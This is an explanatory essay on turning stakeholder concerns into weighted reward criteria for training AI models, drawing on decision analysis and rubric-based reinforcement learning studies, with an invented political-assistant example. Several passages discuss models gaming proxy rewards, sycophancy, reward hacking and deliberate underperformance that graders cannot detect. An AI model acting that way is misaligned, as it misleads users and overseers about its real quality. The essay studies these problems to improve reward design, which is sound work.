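# Turning stakeholder concerns about AI behaviour into a small set of reward criteria

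## What a set of reward criteria has to do

Developers train AI assistants in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Then, in post-training, the developers push the model towards the behaviour they want from an assistant. Researchers call that behaviour, or the values behind it, the alignment target. People agree well enough on the target for much of an assistant's work, such as writing code that runs and getting sums right, but they disagree on other matters. If a few hundred people write down how an assistant should handle abortion or immigration, they will fill many pages and contradict one another, while training needs a single number for each response. The usual way to get from those pages to a number is to reduce them to a short list of criteria and score each response separately on each criterion.

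An invented case makes the job concrete. A developer is building an assistant that answers disputed political questions. It has gathered concerns, meaning things that people say matter to them, in their own words, and has reduced them to four criteria:

- accuracy: factual claims are correct, and the response does not present a settled fact as an open question;
- fair statement of each side: the response puts each main position in terms that its own supporters would accept;
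- no unrequested advocacy: the response does not urge a view on a user who has not asked for one;
- answering the question: the user gets what they asked for, and not a retreat into generalities.

All scores and weights for this assistant are invented too.

### How a reward steers training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its usual three-stage form to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. First, developers teach the model to answer questions instead of continuing a text. Next, people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a second language model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the final stage, which repeats many times, the assistant produces a batch of responses to each prompt,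 the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly.

Training makes whatever raises the reward more frequent, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it. It therefore matters what the reward measures, and this is hard to find out when the reward is learned from comparisons between answers. Suppose three people prefer the same answer about the minimum wage, one for its balance, another for its length, and the third because they agree with its conclusion. The dataset records three identical votes. A reward model trained on such votes may predict the next vote quite well and still give no insight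 into the reasons, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The qualities people say they want in AI responses can differ from the features that predict their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important they found attributes such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, the strongest association of the twelve features tested. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The survey had not asked about any of these features. Cautionary phrases, used as a proxy for safety, had almost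 no association with scores (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

Some of this gap probably comes from crude measurement. The proxy for factuality, for instance, was a count of numbers and capitalised words. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, so some of their apparent preference for length may be a preference for information. But the rating does not separate the two, so a reward model trained on it may well reward length itself.

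### From separate scores to one number

A rubric splits the overall judgement into weighted criteria, and a person or a language model scores each response on every criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives interpretability as its first reason for using a rubric, because a reader can see which criteria a response was rewarded for. Training requires a single number, commonly a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

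*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole chain to medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 rubric items and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. These labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The model in training produced 16 responses per prompt, and a judge model marked each item as met or not met. The reward was the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. Pitfalls were worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding one earned credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup that gives undesirable properties negative weights instead, but its formula also gives credit for their absence. A criterion such as "no unrequested advocacy" could take either form.

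Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full rubric and asking for one overall mark. This did best in their experiments, and they call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle, though easier to interpret. That may be reason enough to use an overall mark for medical questions. It has a more serious drawback on disputed political questions, because people disagree about how to weigh accuracy against restraint, and an overall mark leaves that weighting to the judge model without showing what it is.

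Weighted sums of this sort are much older than language models. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, and public bodies have used it for decades on choices that no single measure can settle. The case studies in the British Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) include sites for a radioactive waste repository, services for exporters and a local authority's budget. Much of the field's work is on how to turn many stakeholder concerns into a list short enough to score and weigh, which is the problem reward designers now face. But a planning authority compares a handful of sites that do not change in response to the formula, whereas a model in training keeps generating new responses and shifts towards those the formula scores highest. A small flaw in the criteria can therefore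 do more damage in training.

The formula itself is simple. In the form that the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives as standard, it reads:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, or V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here V is the overall value of an option; for a reward model, it is the number that training pushes up. Each vᵢ is the option's score on criterion i, typically from 0 for the least desirable level under consideration to 100 for the most desirable. Each wᵢ is that criterion's weight, between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.25 means that ten more points on the criterion add 2.5 points to V. How much those ten points matter depends on what 0 and 100 stand for, so MCDA practitioners prefer swing weights, which they set by asking how much a move from the bottom of the scale to the top would matter.

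A user asks the invented assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Response A sets out the case for and against, with slightly too little evidence, and stops there. Response B covers the research better and answers more fully, but ends by telling the user which party to vote for.

| Criterion | Weight | Score of A | Adds to V(A) | Score of B | Adds to V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
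| Accuracy | 0.35 | 80 | 28.00 | 95 | 33.25 |
| Fair statement of each side | 0.25 | 80 | 20.00 | 85 | 21.25 |
| No unrequested advocacy | 0.15 | 100 | 15.00 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Answering the question | 0.25 | 70 | 17.50 | 95 | 23.75 |
| Total (invented numbers) | 1.00 | | 80.50 | | 81.25 |

Response B wins by 0.75 points. It loses 12 points for electioneering but gains 12.75 for its better research and fuller answer. This can happen because additive aggregation lets a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another. The Government Analysis Function warns of this in its guide, where one partial remedy is to set a minimum level on a criterion and reject any option that falls below it.

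The sum also discards information, since quite different patterns of met criteria can produce the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality. Across four test sets, the average criterion score was 1.7 points higher with this method than with a standard training method. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality. That is plausible for a science answer but doubtful for the political assistant, because a response can answer the question better by doing the advocacy that other users object to.

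Despite its faults, a weighted sum lets people inspect the weight on each criterion. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave, into 329 rubric items. Three smaller open models ranked responses using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers estimated weights from the rankings. For one of the three, Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own rubric item, the researchers could see the mistake and replace the positive weight with a penalty. It would have been much harder to find the same incentive in a single preference score.

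Changing the weights also steered the models. Raising the reward for conservative argument and lowering it for liberal argument, or the reverse, shifted all three models in the intended direction, even on political topics absent from the training data. Each model was trained on the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool, which applies less optimisation pressure than full reinforcement learning. Whether changing the weights works as well under stronger pressure remains open.

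### What makes a target contested

A target is contested when people disagree about what it is, and a shared word can hide the disagreement. Nearly everyone wants the political assistant to be "neutral", but one person means that it should present the strongest case for each side, another that it should stay out of politics altogether, and a third that it should follow the evidence even where that embarrasses one side. A survey with the question "Should the assistant be neutral?" will therefore show broad agreement among people who would reject each other's preferred responses.

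Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that picks out recurring differences between texts, to find what separates the responses raters chose from those they rejected. In the PRISM dataset, with length held constant, responses with a neutral and formal tone were 9 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and those that asserted definitive opinions were 8 points less likely. Responses that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic were 14 points less likely to be chosen. These are associations, and the short descriptions of each feature are approximate. They suggest that raters liked a neutral tone but disliked it when a response declined to give an opinion, which is one of the most obvious ways to be neutral. A single criterion called "neutral" would then have to both reward and penalise a response that did both.

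People may also agree on what a criterion means but disagree on how much it matters. Two users can agree on what counts as unrequested advocacy, and that response B contains it, while one considers it a serious breach and the other a minor flaw in what is still the better answer. Rewording the criterion will not resolve this, because they disagree about its weight. The PRISM survey suggests that such disagreement varies by subject. Participants rated the importance of helpfulness at about 90 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Ratings varied more for safety, with a standard deviation of 25, and for reflecting the participant's own values, with a standard deviation of 26.

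Ordinary preference training can barely represent either sort of disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that the standard model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference. One extension gives each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the common ordering. This accounts for careless annotators, but it still treats a careful annotator who consistently wants something else as noisy. Personalised reward models can represent such differences by fitting separate preferences to individuals or groups, but they do not help a developer who has to pick one behaviour for everybody.

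Pooling datasets can make the conflict even harder to see. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, favoured responses that deflected unethical requests, whereas the strongest preference among users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, was against refusals. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so the resulting reward reflects some compromise between the two groups that nobody chose.

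Separate criteria do not settle whose view should win. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose their priorities when a reward model is interpretable. But if the criteria are good, people can see what they are choosing between.

### Six requirements, two of them at odds

MCDA textbooks agree to a striking degree on what "good" means here. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, distil six requirements from them:

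- Complete: the criteria cover all the important consequences and the concerns of stakeholders.
- Concise: the list is brief while keeping its scope.
- Non-redundant: no two criteria give credit for the same thing, even in part.
- Understandable: any interested person can tell what each criterion means.
- Measurable: a judge can say how well an option does on it, if need be with a proxy or a purpose-built scale.
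- Preferentially independent: the trade-off people would accept between two criteria does not depend on how the option does on the others. The additive formula is valid only under this condition, and a stakeholder who answers "it depends" when asked for a trade-off may be signalling that it fails.

Gaebler and colleagues ask that reward rubrics have coverage, items that each capture a single behaviour, scales on which a higher score always means more of that behaviour, and items that a judge can score consistently from the material it is given. Most of these requirements match the older list, but they leave out conciseness and preferential independence, even though they add the scores up.

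The omission of conciseness is deliberate. They want broad coverage because changing the weight of one behaviour may shift others that the rubric does not represent, and broad coverage takes many items, 329 in this rubric. Environmental planners also tend to accumulate objectives, and Marttunen and colleagues list several causes: specialists describe their own field in detail, some stakeholders propose objectives that favour the option they already prefer, and analysts keep an item they could justify dropping because somebody cares about it. Past a certain point, the additions draw attention away from what matters most, make biased weights more likely and wear out the participants. Cutting can also cause problems, since a merged objective can become too general to score, and the people whose concern has vanished may reject the result.

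There is no agreed limit on the number of criteria. The Department for Communities and Local Government considers six to twenty typical and allows upwards of a hundred for something like the siting of a nuclear waste facility. Using a language model as the judge relaxes the limit somewhat, because it does not get tired. Still, Gaebler and colleagues cut their working set to 89 items, partly to save on grading, and Yazdani and colleagues count the growing number of calls to the judge as a drawback of long rubrics. The tighter limit is how many weights people can discuss. They can argue sensibly about four, perhaps about ten, and hardly about 329, which is one reason to estimate weights from AI feedback. But when the target is contested, doing this takes away the decision stakeholders most need to make themselves.

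There is also experimental evidence against short lists. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed set of generic, equally weighted criteria on every prompt, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. Their trial covered medicine and science and used one small model, so it is not direct evidence against using four criteria for political questions. It does suggest keeping the four criteria fixed as the things people discuss and weigh, and placing more specific items under them that change with the question. For the minimum wage, "states what studies have found about job losses" would come under accuracy. MCDA does the same when it arranges objectives in a hierarchy.

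### Three ways to lose something that matters

A concern can drop out of the reward because no criterion covers it. If nobody thought to list condescension, for example, the political assistant can grow steadily more condescending with no change in its score. Its score may even rise if talking down to the user makes an explanation look more thorough. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, as a basic limitation of their own method, that it does not directly control behaviours missing from the rubric and that training pressure can push the model towards them.

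Merging concerns loses information in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the developer combines fair statement and restraint into one criterion called "neutrality", and the judge averages the two. A polite refusal that states neither side (0 for fairness, 100 for restraint) gets 50. An excellent account of both sides that ends with a voting recommendation (100 and 0) also gets 50. Both concerns still affect the score, but training rewards the two responses equally. Gaebler and colleagues score liberal and conservative argument as separate items for the same reason. On a single left-to-right scale, a response that develops both positions and one that develops neither would both score in the middle.

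The remaining danger is that other criteria outweigh the one that matters. This happened with response B, which won even though the rubric included advocacy and the judge spotted it. Long lists make this more likely. If the developer adds four style criteria at a weight of 0.10 each and shrinks the original weights to make room, the weight on advocacy falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and the most blatant electioneering can then lower a response's score by at most 9 points out of 100. Marttunen and colleagues note that a shorter list reduces the risk that many minor objectives override an important one. Outweighing is easy to detect because the low advocacy score stays on the sheet, whereas an omitted concern has no score.

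## From raw concerns to criteria that can be scored

A developer who asks people what they want from an assistant usually ends up with a combined list that is far too long, even though most of the individual answers leave out things the respondents care about. The developer has to shorten this list but can't do so well without knowing what is missing.

### Long group lists from short individual ones

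Specialist detail, tactical suggestions and analysts who dislike saying no all lengthen a list of criteria. Marttunen and colleagues add other causes from environmental planning. The law requires planners to assess many kinds of impact. Scientists and engineers already work with large sets of indicators and may want all of them included. The wish to avoid regret also leads to very detailed analysis.

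People would propose similar additions for the invented political assistant. A lawyer asks for a criterion on election rules, an engineer proposes a toxicity score because the company already computes one, and a campaigner asks for "respect for tradition", expecting it to favour answers she agrees with. Her criterion goes on the list because few people will object to it in a meeting.

Individuals, by contrast, have difficulty thinking of all their objectives. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and matched their own entries to it. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had failed to think of.

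| Decision | Participants analysed | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already on the participant's own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, participants had listed fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant, and the ones they missed included important ones. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas had been their own. Of these students, 35% had left out the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had left out at least one of their top five. The internship students were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the importance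 of the objectives they had forgotten 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

To test whether people ticked objectives only because the master list suggested them, the researchers in the internship study added one that no participant had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not rating everything highly. The students also matched their own entries to the master list loosely (one matched "an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts), which makes their lists look more complete than they were. The studies do not show that the omissions led to worse decisions.

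Keeney found much the same in a company. In 1995 he began interviewing twelve executives of Seagate's new software business, for about an hour each, about what the business should achieve. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, then sent each person a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%. Only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the full list described what the company wanted, but they did not tick items individually, so the 36% is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student results.

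A simple explanation for why groups produce longer lists than individuals is that each person remembers a different part of what matters, so a dozen short lists add up to a long one. Marttunen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to Bond and colleagues having studied hypothetical personal decisions without a facilitator. That does not fit the internship students, whose decision was real, or the Seagate executives, who had a facilitator. A group's list can still have gaps if its members are alike. Forty party activists, for example, might write pages about fairness to their own side and nothing about whether a busy reader can find the answer.

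### Asking in a way that helps people remember

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the reasons people miss some of their own objectives and for remedies. They first showed 94 students which objectives they had missed when listing theirs for buying a poster, and asked why. Of the usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, for instance by focusing on a few aspects, and 36% described not thinking hard enough.

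Giving people examples did not reduce the number of objectives they missed. Students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The researchers suggest that examples can anchor people on the topics they cover. Giving people category headings at the start led them to write more entries, but they still missed an average of 7.9 objectives.

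A second attempt at listing objectives worked much better if people believed they had something to add. In an experiment with 295 students, those who were only asked to review their list added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones are just as important, added 2.77. When the same message came with a request for at least three, six or nine more, the averages rose to 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87. The students rated the additions about as important as their original entries (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9).

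For the political assistant, this suggests a survey in two passes. People first write down their concerns without seeing any criteria, because examples such as "accuracy" or "neutrality" may narrow their thinking. They then learn that most people miss about half of their own concerns, and try to double their list, perhaps with headings such as "when you agree with the answer" and "when you disagree with it". Bond and colleagues advise holding any group discussion only after this, since other people's ideas can draw participants away from their own. They also recommend that a public agency give each stakeholder a record of how the combined list accounts for that person's objectives, and a developer will need the same record if it later merges or drops concerns.

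### Two public exercises

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which about a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, combined similar ideas and left out statements that lacked enough agreement across opinion groups. They then reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between two responses, the form that Anthropic's training method needed.

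Filtering statements by agreement makes sense for a document that most participants should be able to accept, but it removes too much when the target is contested. If half of the participants strongly support "the assistant should stay out of politics" and the other half reject it, the filter drops the statement, even though the developer particularly needs to know about that disagreement.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) started instead from an existing document, the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative responses to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with those the Spec implied. The two mostly matched, and OpenAI changed the Spec to reflect some of the differences but not others. Starting from an existing document avoids much of the work of condensing concerns, and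 concrete responses are easier to judge than abstract principles. This method can correct a rule that people dislike, but it is less likely to uncover a concern that appears in neither the Spec nor the sample responses.

### Asking why a concern matters

Decision analysts usually start shortening a list by asking what each entry is for, rather than by voting on it. A fundamental objective, or end, matters in itself for the decision at hand, whereas a means objective matters because it helps achieve something else. The same objective can be either, depending on the person. Bond and colleagues give the example of learning, which is an end for someone who enjoys knowledge and a means for someone who only wants a pay rise.

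*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an end towards a means. "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" places a narrow concern under a broader objective, and "What do you mean by that?" breaks a vague concern into parts. For example, someone who wants the political assistant to check the latest figures may explain that old figures are often wrong. When asked why wrong figures matter, they may say only that an assistant should not tell people false things, which is an end and gives the criterion of accuracy.

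A means-ends network has an arrow from each means to whatever it serves. Keeney's network for Seagate arranged the 39 objectives into eight groups, with arrows showing which influenced which. The table below does the same in a simpler form for twelve invented concerns. It also marks proxies, which are measurable signs of an end but may not help bring it about.

| Concern, in the person's words | Why it matters to them | Sorted as | Criterion it serves |
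|---|---|---|---|
| Get the facts right | It matters in itself | End | Accuracy |
| Check the latest figures | Old figures are often wrong | Means | Accuracy |
| Give plenty of sources | A sourced claim is more likely to be true | Proxy | Accuracy |
| Put our case the way we would put it | It matters in itself | End | Fair statement of each side |
| Don't use loaded words | They make one side look foolish | Means | Fair statement of each side |
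| Give both sides the same number of words | A short summary suggests a weak case | Proxy | Fair statement of each side |
| Don't tell me how to vote | It matters in itself | End | No unrequested advocacy |
| Never write "I think" | It usually introduces an opinion | Proxy | No unrequested advocacy |
| Stay out of politics | A company should not sway elections | Means | No unrequested advocacy |
| Answer what I asked | It matters in itself | End | Answering the question |
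| Skip the disclaimers | They bury the answer | Means | Answering the question |
| Let people make up their own minds | It matters in itself | End | None directly |

The questioning can uncover a shared goal behind opposing demands. Someone who wants the assistant to stay out of politics and someone who wants it to discuss politics freely may both object to a company swaying elections. The criterion "no unrequested advocacy" meets that concern without requiring silence. But another person may want silence because they expect the assistant to get political facts wrong, and a third may think that machines have no place in politics at all. The third person wants silence for its own sake, so further questioning won't turn that demand into one of the four criteria, and the developer has a real disagreement to record. The developer should therefore ask people why they raised a concern rather than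 guess their reasons.

The last row of the table raises the question of when to stop asking what a criterion is for. Restraint and fair statement arguably serve to let people make up their own minds, so one could keep asking and end up with a single criterion. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the ends should match the decision, meaning that the available options include everything the decision-maker could do to affect those ends. Whether people think for themselves about politics depends on newspapers, schools and friends, and on months of use, but a reward model scores one response at a time. For the narrower decision of how to score a response, the four criteria serve as ends, even though they are means in a wider one.

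The standard advice is then to score options on the ends only. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for the oil industry, illustrates this with a pipeline. Preventing accidents is a means of avoiding deaths and environmental damage, and of keeping the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. Scoring accidents alongside deaths, damage, costs and revenue would count the same benefits twice. Scoring the political assistant on both accuracy and checking the latest figures would create the same problem.

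A means that is no longer scored can still be useful. Bond and colleagues note that means help people think of new options, and here people can use them to get ideas for the training data. The judge can also use them as a guide to what to look for under a criterion. For example, "Don't use loaded words" is a good grading note for fair statement, as long as the response earns no separate points for following it.

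### Why stakeholders should not weigh proxies

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, studied how people weigh proxies in decisions about pollution control, where emissions can stand in for illness. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, report that participants systematically gave emissions too much weight compared with illness itself. Marttunen and colleagues explain that people given a proxy must work out for themselves how strongly it relates to the objective. Many participants lack the expertise to do this, so they may fall back on simple rules of thumb.

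Something similar could happen if a survey asked how important it is for the political assistant to cite sources. To answer well, people would need to know how much citations improve accuracy, which depends on how often the assistant cites a study that does not support its claim. Most people will not know this, so they will probably rate the importance of accuracy instead, and the developer would then give that weight to the number of links. This extends a finding about emissions to a new setting, but both cases require the same kind of judgement.

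A partial remedy in environmental work is to have experts judge the technical detail at the bottom of the hierarchy and stakeholders weigh only the broad objectives at the top. For the assistant, specialists would decide which signs of accuracy a judge should look for, and the public would weigh accuracy against the other three criteria. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert warn that lay people may struggle to understand everything a broad objective contains. People setting the weights therefore need to see a few sample responses for each criterion.

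### Choosing the cheapest measures that cover the causes

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with the same questioning but can end up keeping the means. In their driving examples, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to the end of minimising time, and "drive smoothly" leads to minimising passenger discomfort. The designer next looks for measurable outcome variables to serve as proxies for the ends, such as trip duration for time or peak acceleration for collisions. This usually produces more variables than the reward needs, so the designer then finds the least burdensome subset that accounts for them all.

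To do this, the designer draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects and no loops. Each variable v has a cost c(v), for example the cost of measuring it. The designer also marks the variables that the reward must account for. A chosen set S covers a variable if either of these holds:

- the variable is itself in S;
- the variable has at least one parent (a variable with an arrow into it), and S covers every parent.

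The task is to cover all the marked variables while making the total cost Σ c(v) of the set as small as possible.

Suppose the political assistant's accuracy has two causes: whether it consulted current evidence and whether it reported that evidence correctly. To use invented costs, having an expert check every fact costs 10 units per response, inspecting the search log costs 2, and comparing the claims with the retrieved documents costs 3. The designer can measure accuracy directly for 10 units or measure both causes for 5. The search log alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the assistant reported the evidence correctly.

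Shi and Knox prove that a set is a valid cover exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from a starting variable to a marked one. This lets them use standard network-flow algorithms. If each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, the largest possible flow equals the cost of the lowest-cost cover. In the example, 2 units can flow through one cause and 3 through the other, so the lowest cost is again 5.

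Like MCDA, Shi and Knox aim not to reward both a cause and its effect. But MCDA keeps the effect that people care about, while the cheapest cover may keep only the causes. Keeping only the causes is sensible if the graph is complete and the causes determine the effect, but the graph contains only the causes that somebody thought of. If the designer forgets that an assistant can misreport what it reads, consulting evidence becomes the only parent of accuracy in the graph, and inspecting the log for 2 units counts as full coverage. Training would then reward an assistant that looks up five studies and misreports all of them. Bond and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that people will list every relevant cause from memory.

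Training can also weaken a causal link that held before. Consulting evidence usually makes an assistant more accurate if it does so to answer well, but an assistant rewarded for the consulting itself has no need to use what it finds. Shi and Knox recognise that a model can game proxies, and suggest using several so that gaming them all would require something close to the intended behaviour. They also criticise rewards that encode how people think a task should be done instead of the result they want, and replacing a result with its causes risks the same mistake. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so the size of the risk is unknown.

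The finding of Fischer and colleagues raises a further objection to the last step of the framework, in which a person chooses between pairs of invented outcomes described by the selected variables. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of reward terms and κ rises with the precision required. But if the selected variables are causes, the person is weighing stand-ins for what they care about. The procedure will not reveal mistakes either, because every question splits the remaining combinations and either answer leaves some of them possible. No contradiction can appear, even if the person misjudged a proxy or two people with opposite views took turns answering.

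There is still a good case for measuring causes when the end cannot be measured during training. Someone scoring a response cannot observe whether its reader will vote more thoughtfully next year, and an expert cannot check the facts in millions of answers. A reasonable compromise for the political assistant is to let people weigh the four ends, score them with measures that are easier to apply, and regularly compare those measures with expert judgements on a sample. If the easier measure of accuracy rises while the expert score stays flat, the developer needs a different measure.

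### From Claude's constitution to 329 items

Gaebler and colleagues worked from Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude instead of collecting concerns, so their rubric cannot show what the public would have added. Their work is most useful as a detailed account of how to turn broad principles into items that a judge can score.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, divided the constitution into parts and gave each to a sub-agent, a separate instance of the model. The sub-agents listed behaviours that the constitution encourages or discourages and wrote an item for each, with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item concerns clever arguments for crossing the constitution's absolute limits. A response scores 0 if it stays firm or no such argument comes up, 1 if it wavers in what it says, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.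 The finished items fall into eight families, and about 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

The researchers revised the items over several passes to meet their four requirements:

- Coverage: they included matters such as accuracy and clarity, which their experiments did not target.
- Coherence: they split items that combined distinct behaviours, such as an early one on political balance.
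- Monotonicity: they scored harsh feedback and soft feedback separately, because on a single scale the best response would lie in the middle.
- Judgeability: they dropped deliberate underperformance, since a grader cannot detect it from one response without knowing what the model is capable of.

To test the wording of the items, a smaller model scored the same set of responses repeatedly, and editor agents looked for items that it scored inconsistently or consistently misread. The editors rewrote these items and tried them on new responses.

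In the sycophancy item, a better measurement replaced a proxy. The first version looked for signs such as praise, but some work deserves praise, and penalising it could make a model cold without making it more independent. The revised grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new response and checks whether the model's verdict has changed. This is much closer to measuring what people object to in sycophancy, though every score requires an extra response. A developer could test the political assistant similarly by removing hints about the user's party and checking whether the account of each side changes.

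To cut the rubric to 89 active items, the researchers set aside most of those on which the responses hardly differed. The three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) then produced the rankings behind the starting weights. Each read the full constitution, picked the best response to a prompt, then the best of those left, and so on until the ranking was complete. The statistical model that connects rankings to weights, called Plackett–Luce, assumes that at each step the chance of picking response i is:

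P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, the weighted total of its item scores, and the sum runs over the responses still available. For example, if three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being ranked top. The second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the probability of this complete order is about 49%. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the observed rankings most probable, using about 800 rankings for each model.

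These weights describe how a fairly small language model applied the constitution. They do not show what Anthropic or the public would choose. Each model also scored the items, ranked the responses and was then trained, so a misunderstanding of the constitution could affect every stage. Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, which shows that such errors occur.

Changing the weights on liberal and conservative argument had large effects on the models' political lean. The researchers trained on questions from 18 political topics and also tested the models on seven others, including abortion, guns and climate. The resulting models covered a range of political lean comparable to that of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. Changing two of the 89 weights can therefore move an assistant across most of that range, which is a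 strong reason to let stakeholders see the weights.

Raising the weight on four items about helpfulness made responses more helpful but more harmful. The researchers had selected prompts for which the more helpful of two existing responses was less safe, so the test already included some conflict between helpfulness and safety. In such cases, weights can set the balance between the two aims without removing the conflict.

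In another experiment, leaving something out of the rubric helped protect against bias. The researchers altered a growing share of the preferences about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, which then also showed it in film recommendations. The rubric-based rewards changed little. They included an item for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender benefited, so they could hardly favour the stereotype. A short list of criteria can therefore keep out unwanted influences or legitimate concerns, depending on whether anyone checked what was missing.

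The behaviours remained partly linked. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when the researchers had pushed it strongly towards conservative answers. The researchers consider some interaction natural, because judgements about harm are partly political. Scores on general knowledge tests stayed broadly stable, though some trained models scored below their untrained versions. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Because the behaviours interact, a developer of the political assistant who raises the weight on answering the question should measure political lean again afterwards, even if the criteria for fairness and advocacy are unchanged.

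## Finding criteria that count the same thing twice

Asking people why a concern matters removes some duplicates before anyone scores a response, but others show up only in the scores. Suppose the developer of the political assistant is considering adding a criterion, "equal depth", which measures whether a response develops each side's case to the same extent. A judge model scores a few hundred responses on all the criteria. Responses that do well on equal depth nearly always do well on fair statement too, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.) Neither criterion correlates with accuracy.

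If accuracy, fair statement and equal depth were the only criteria and had equal weight, fair statement and equal depth would together hold 67% of the total. That may be what people want if the two measure different things. But if they measure the same thing, balance counts twice as much as accuracy, although nobody decided that it should. A correlation of 0.9 is consistent with both cases, so the developer has to find out why the two criteria are correlated.

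### Four reasons for a high correlation

Marttunen and colleagues give three explanations for a strong positive correlation between two objectives in an environmental decision. The objectives may overlap, like the ecological quality of a lake and its water quality. One may be a means to the other, as when reducing the phosphorus flowing into a lake reduces algae growth. Or they may share a cause. For example, badly maintained sewers contaminate groundwater and also break more often. When a language model is the judge, two criteria can also correlate because the model fails to distinguish them and bases both scores on one general impression.

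| Reason for the correlation | Invented example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
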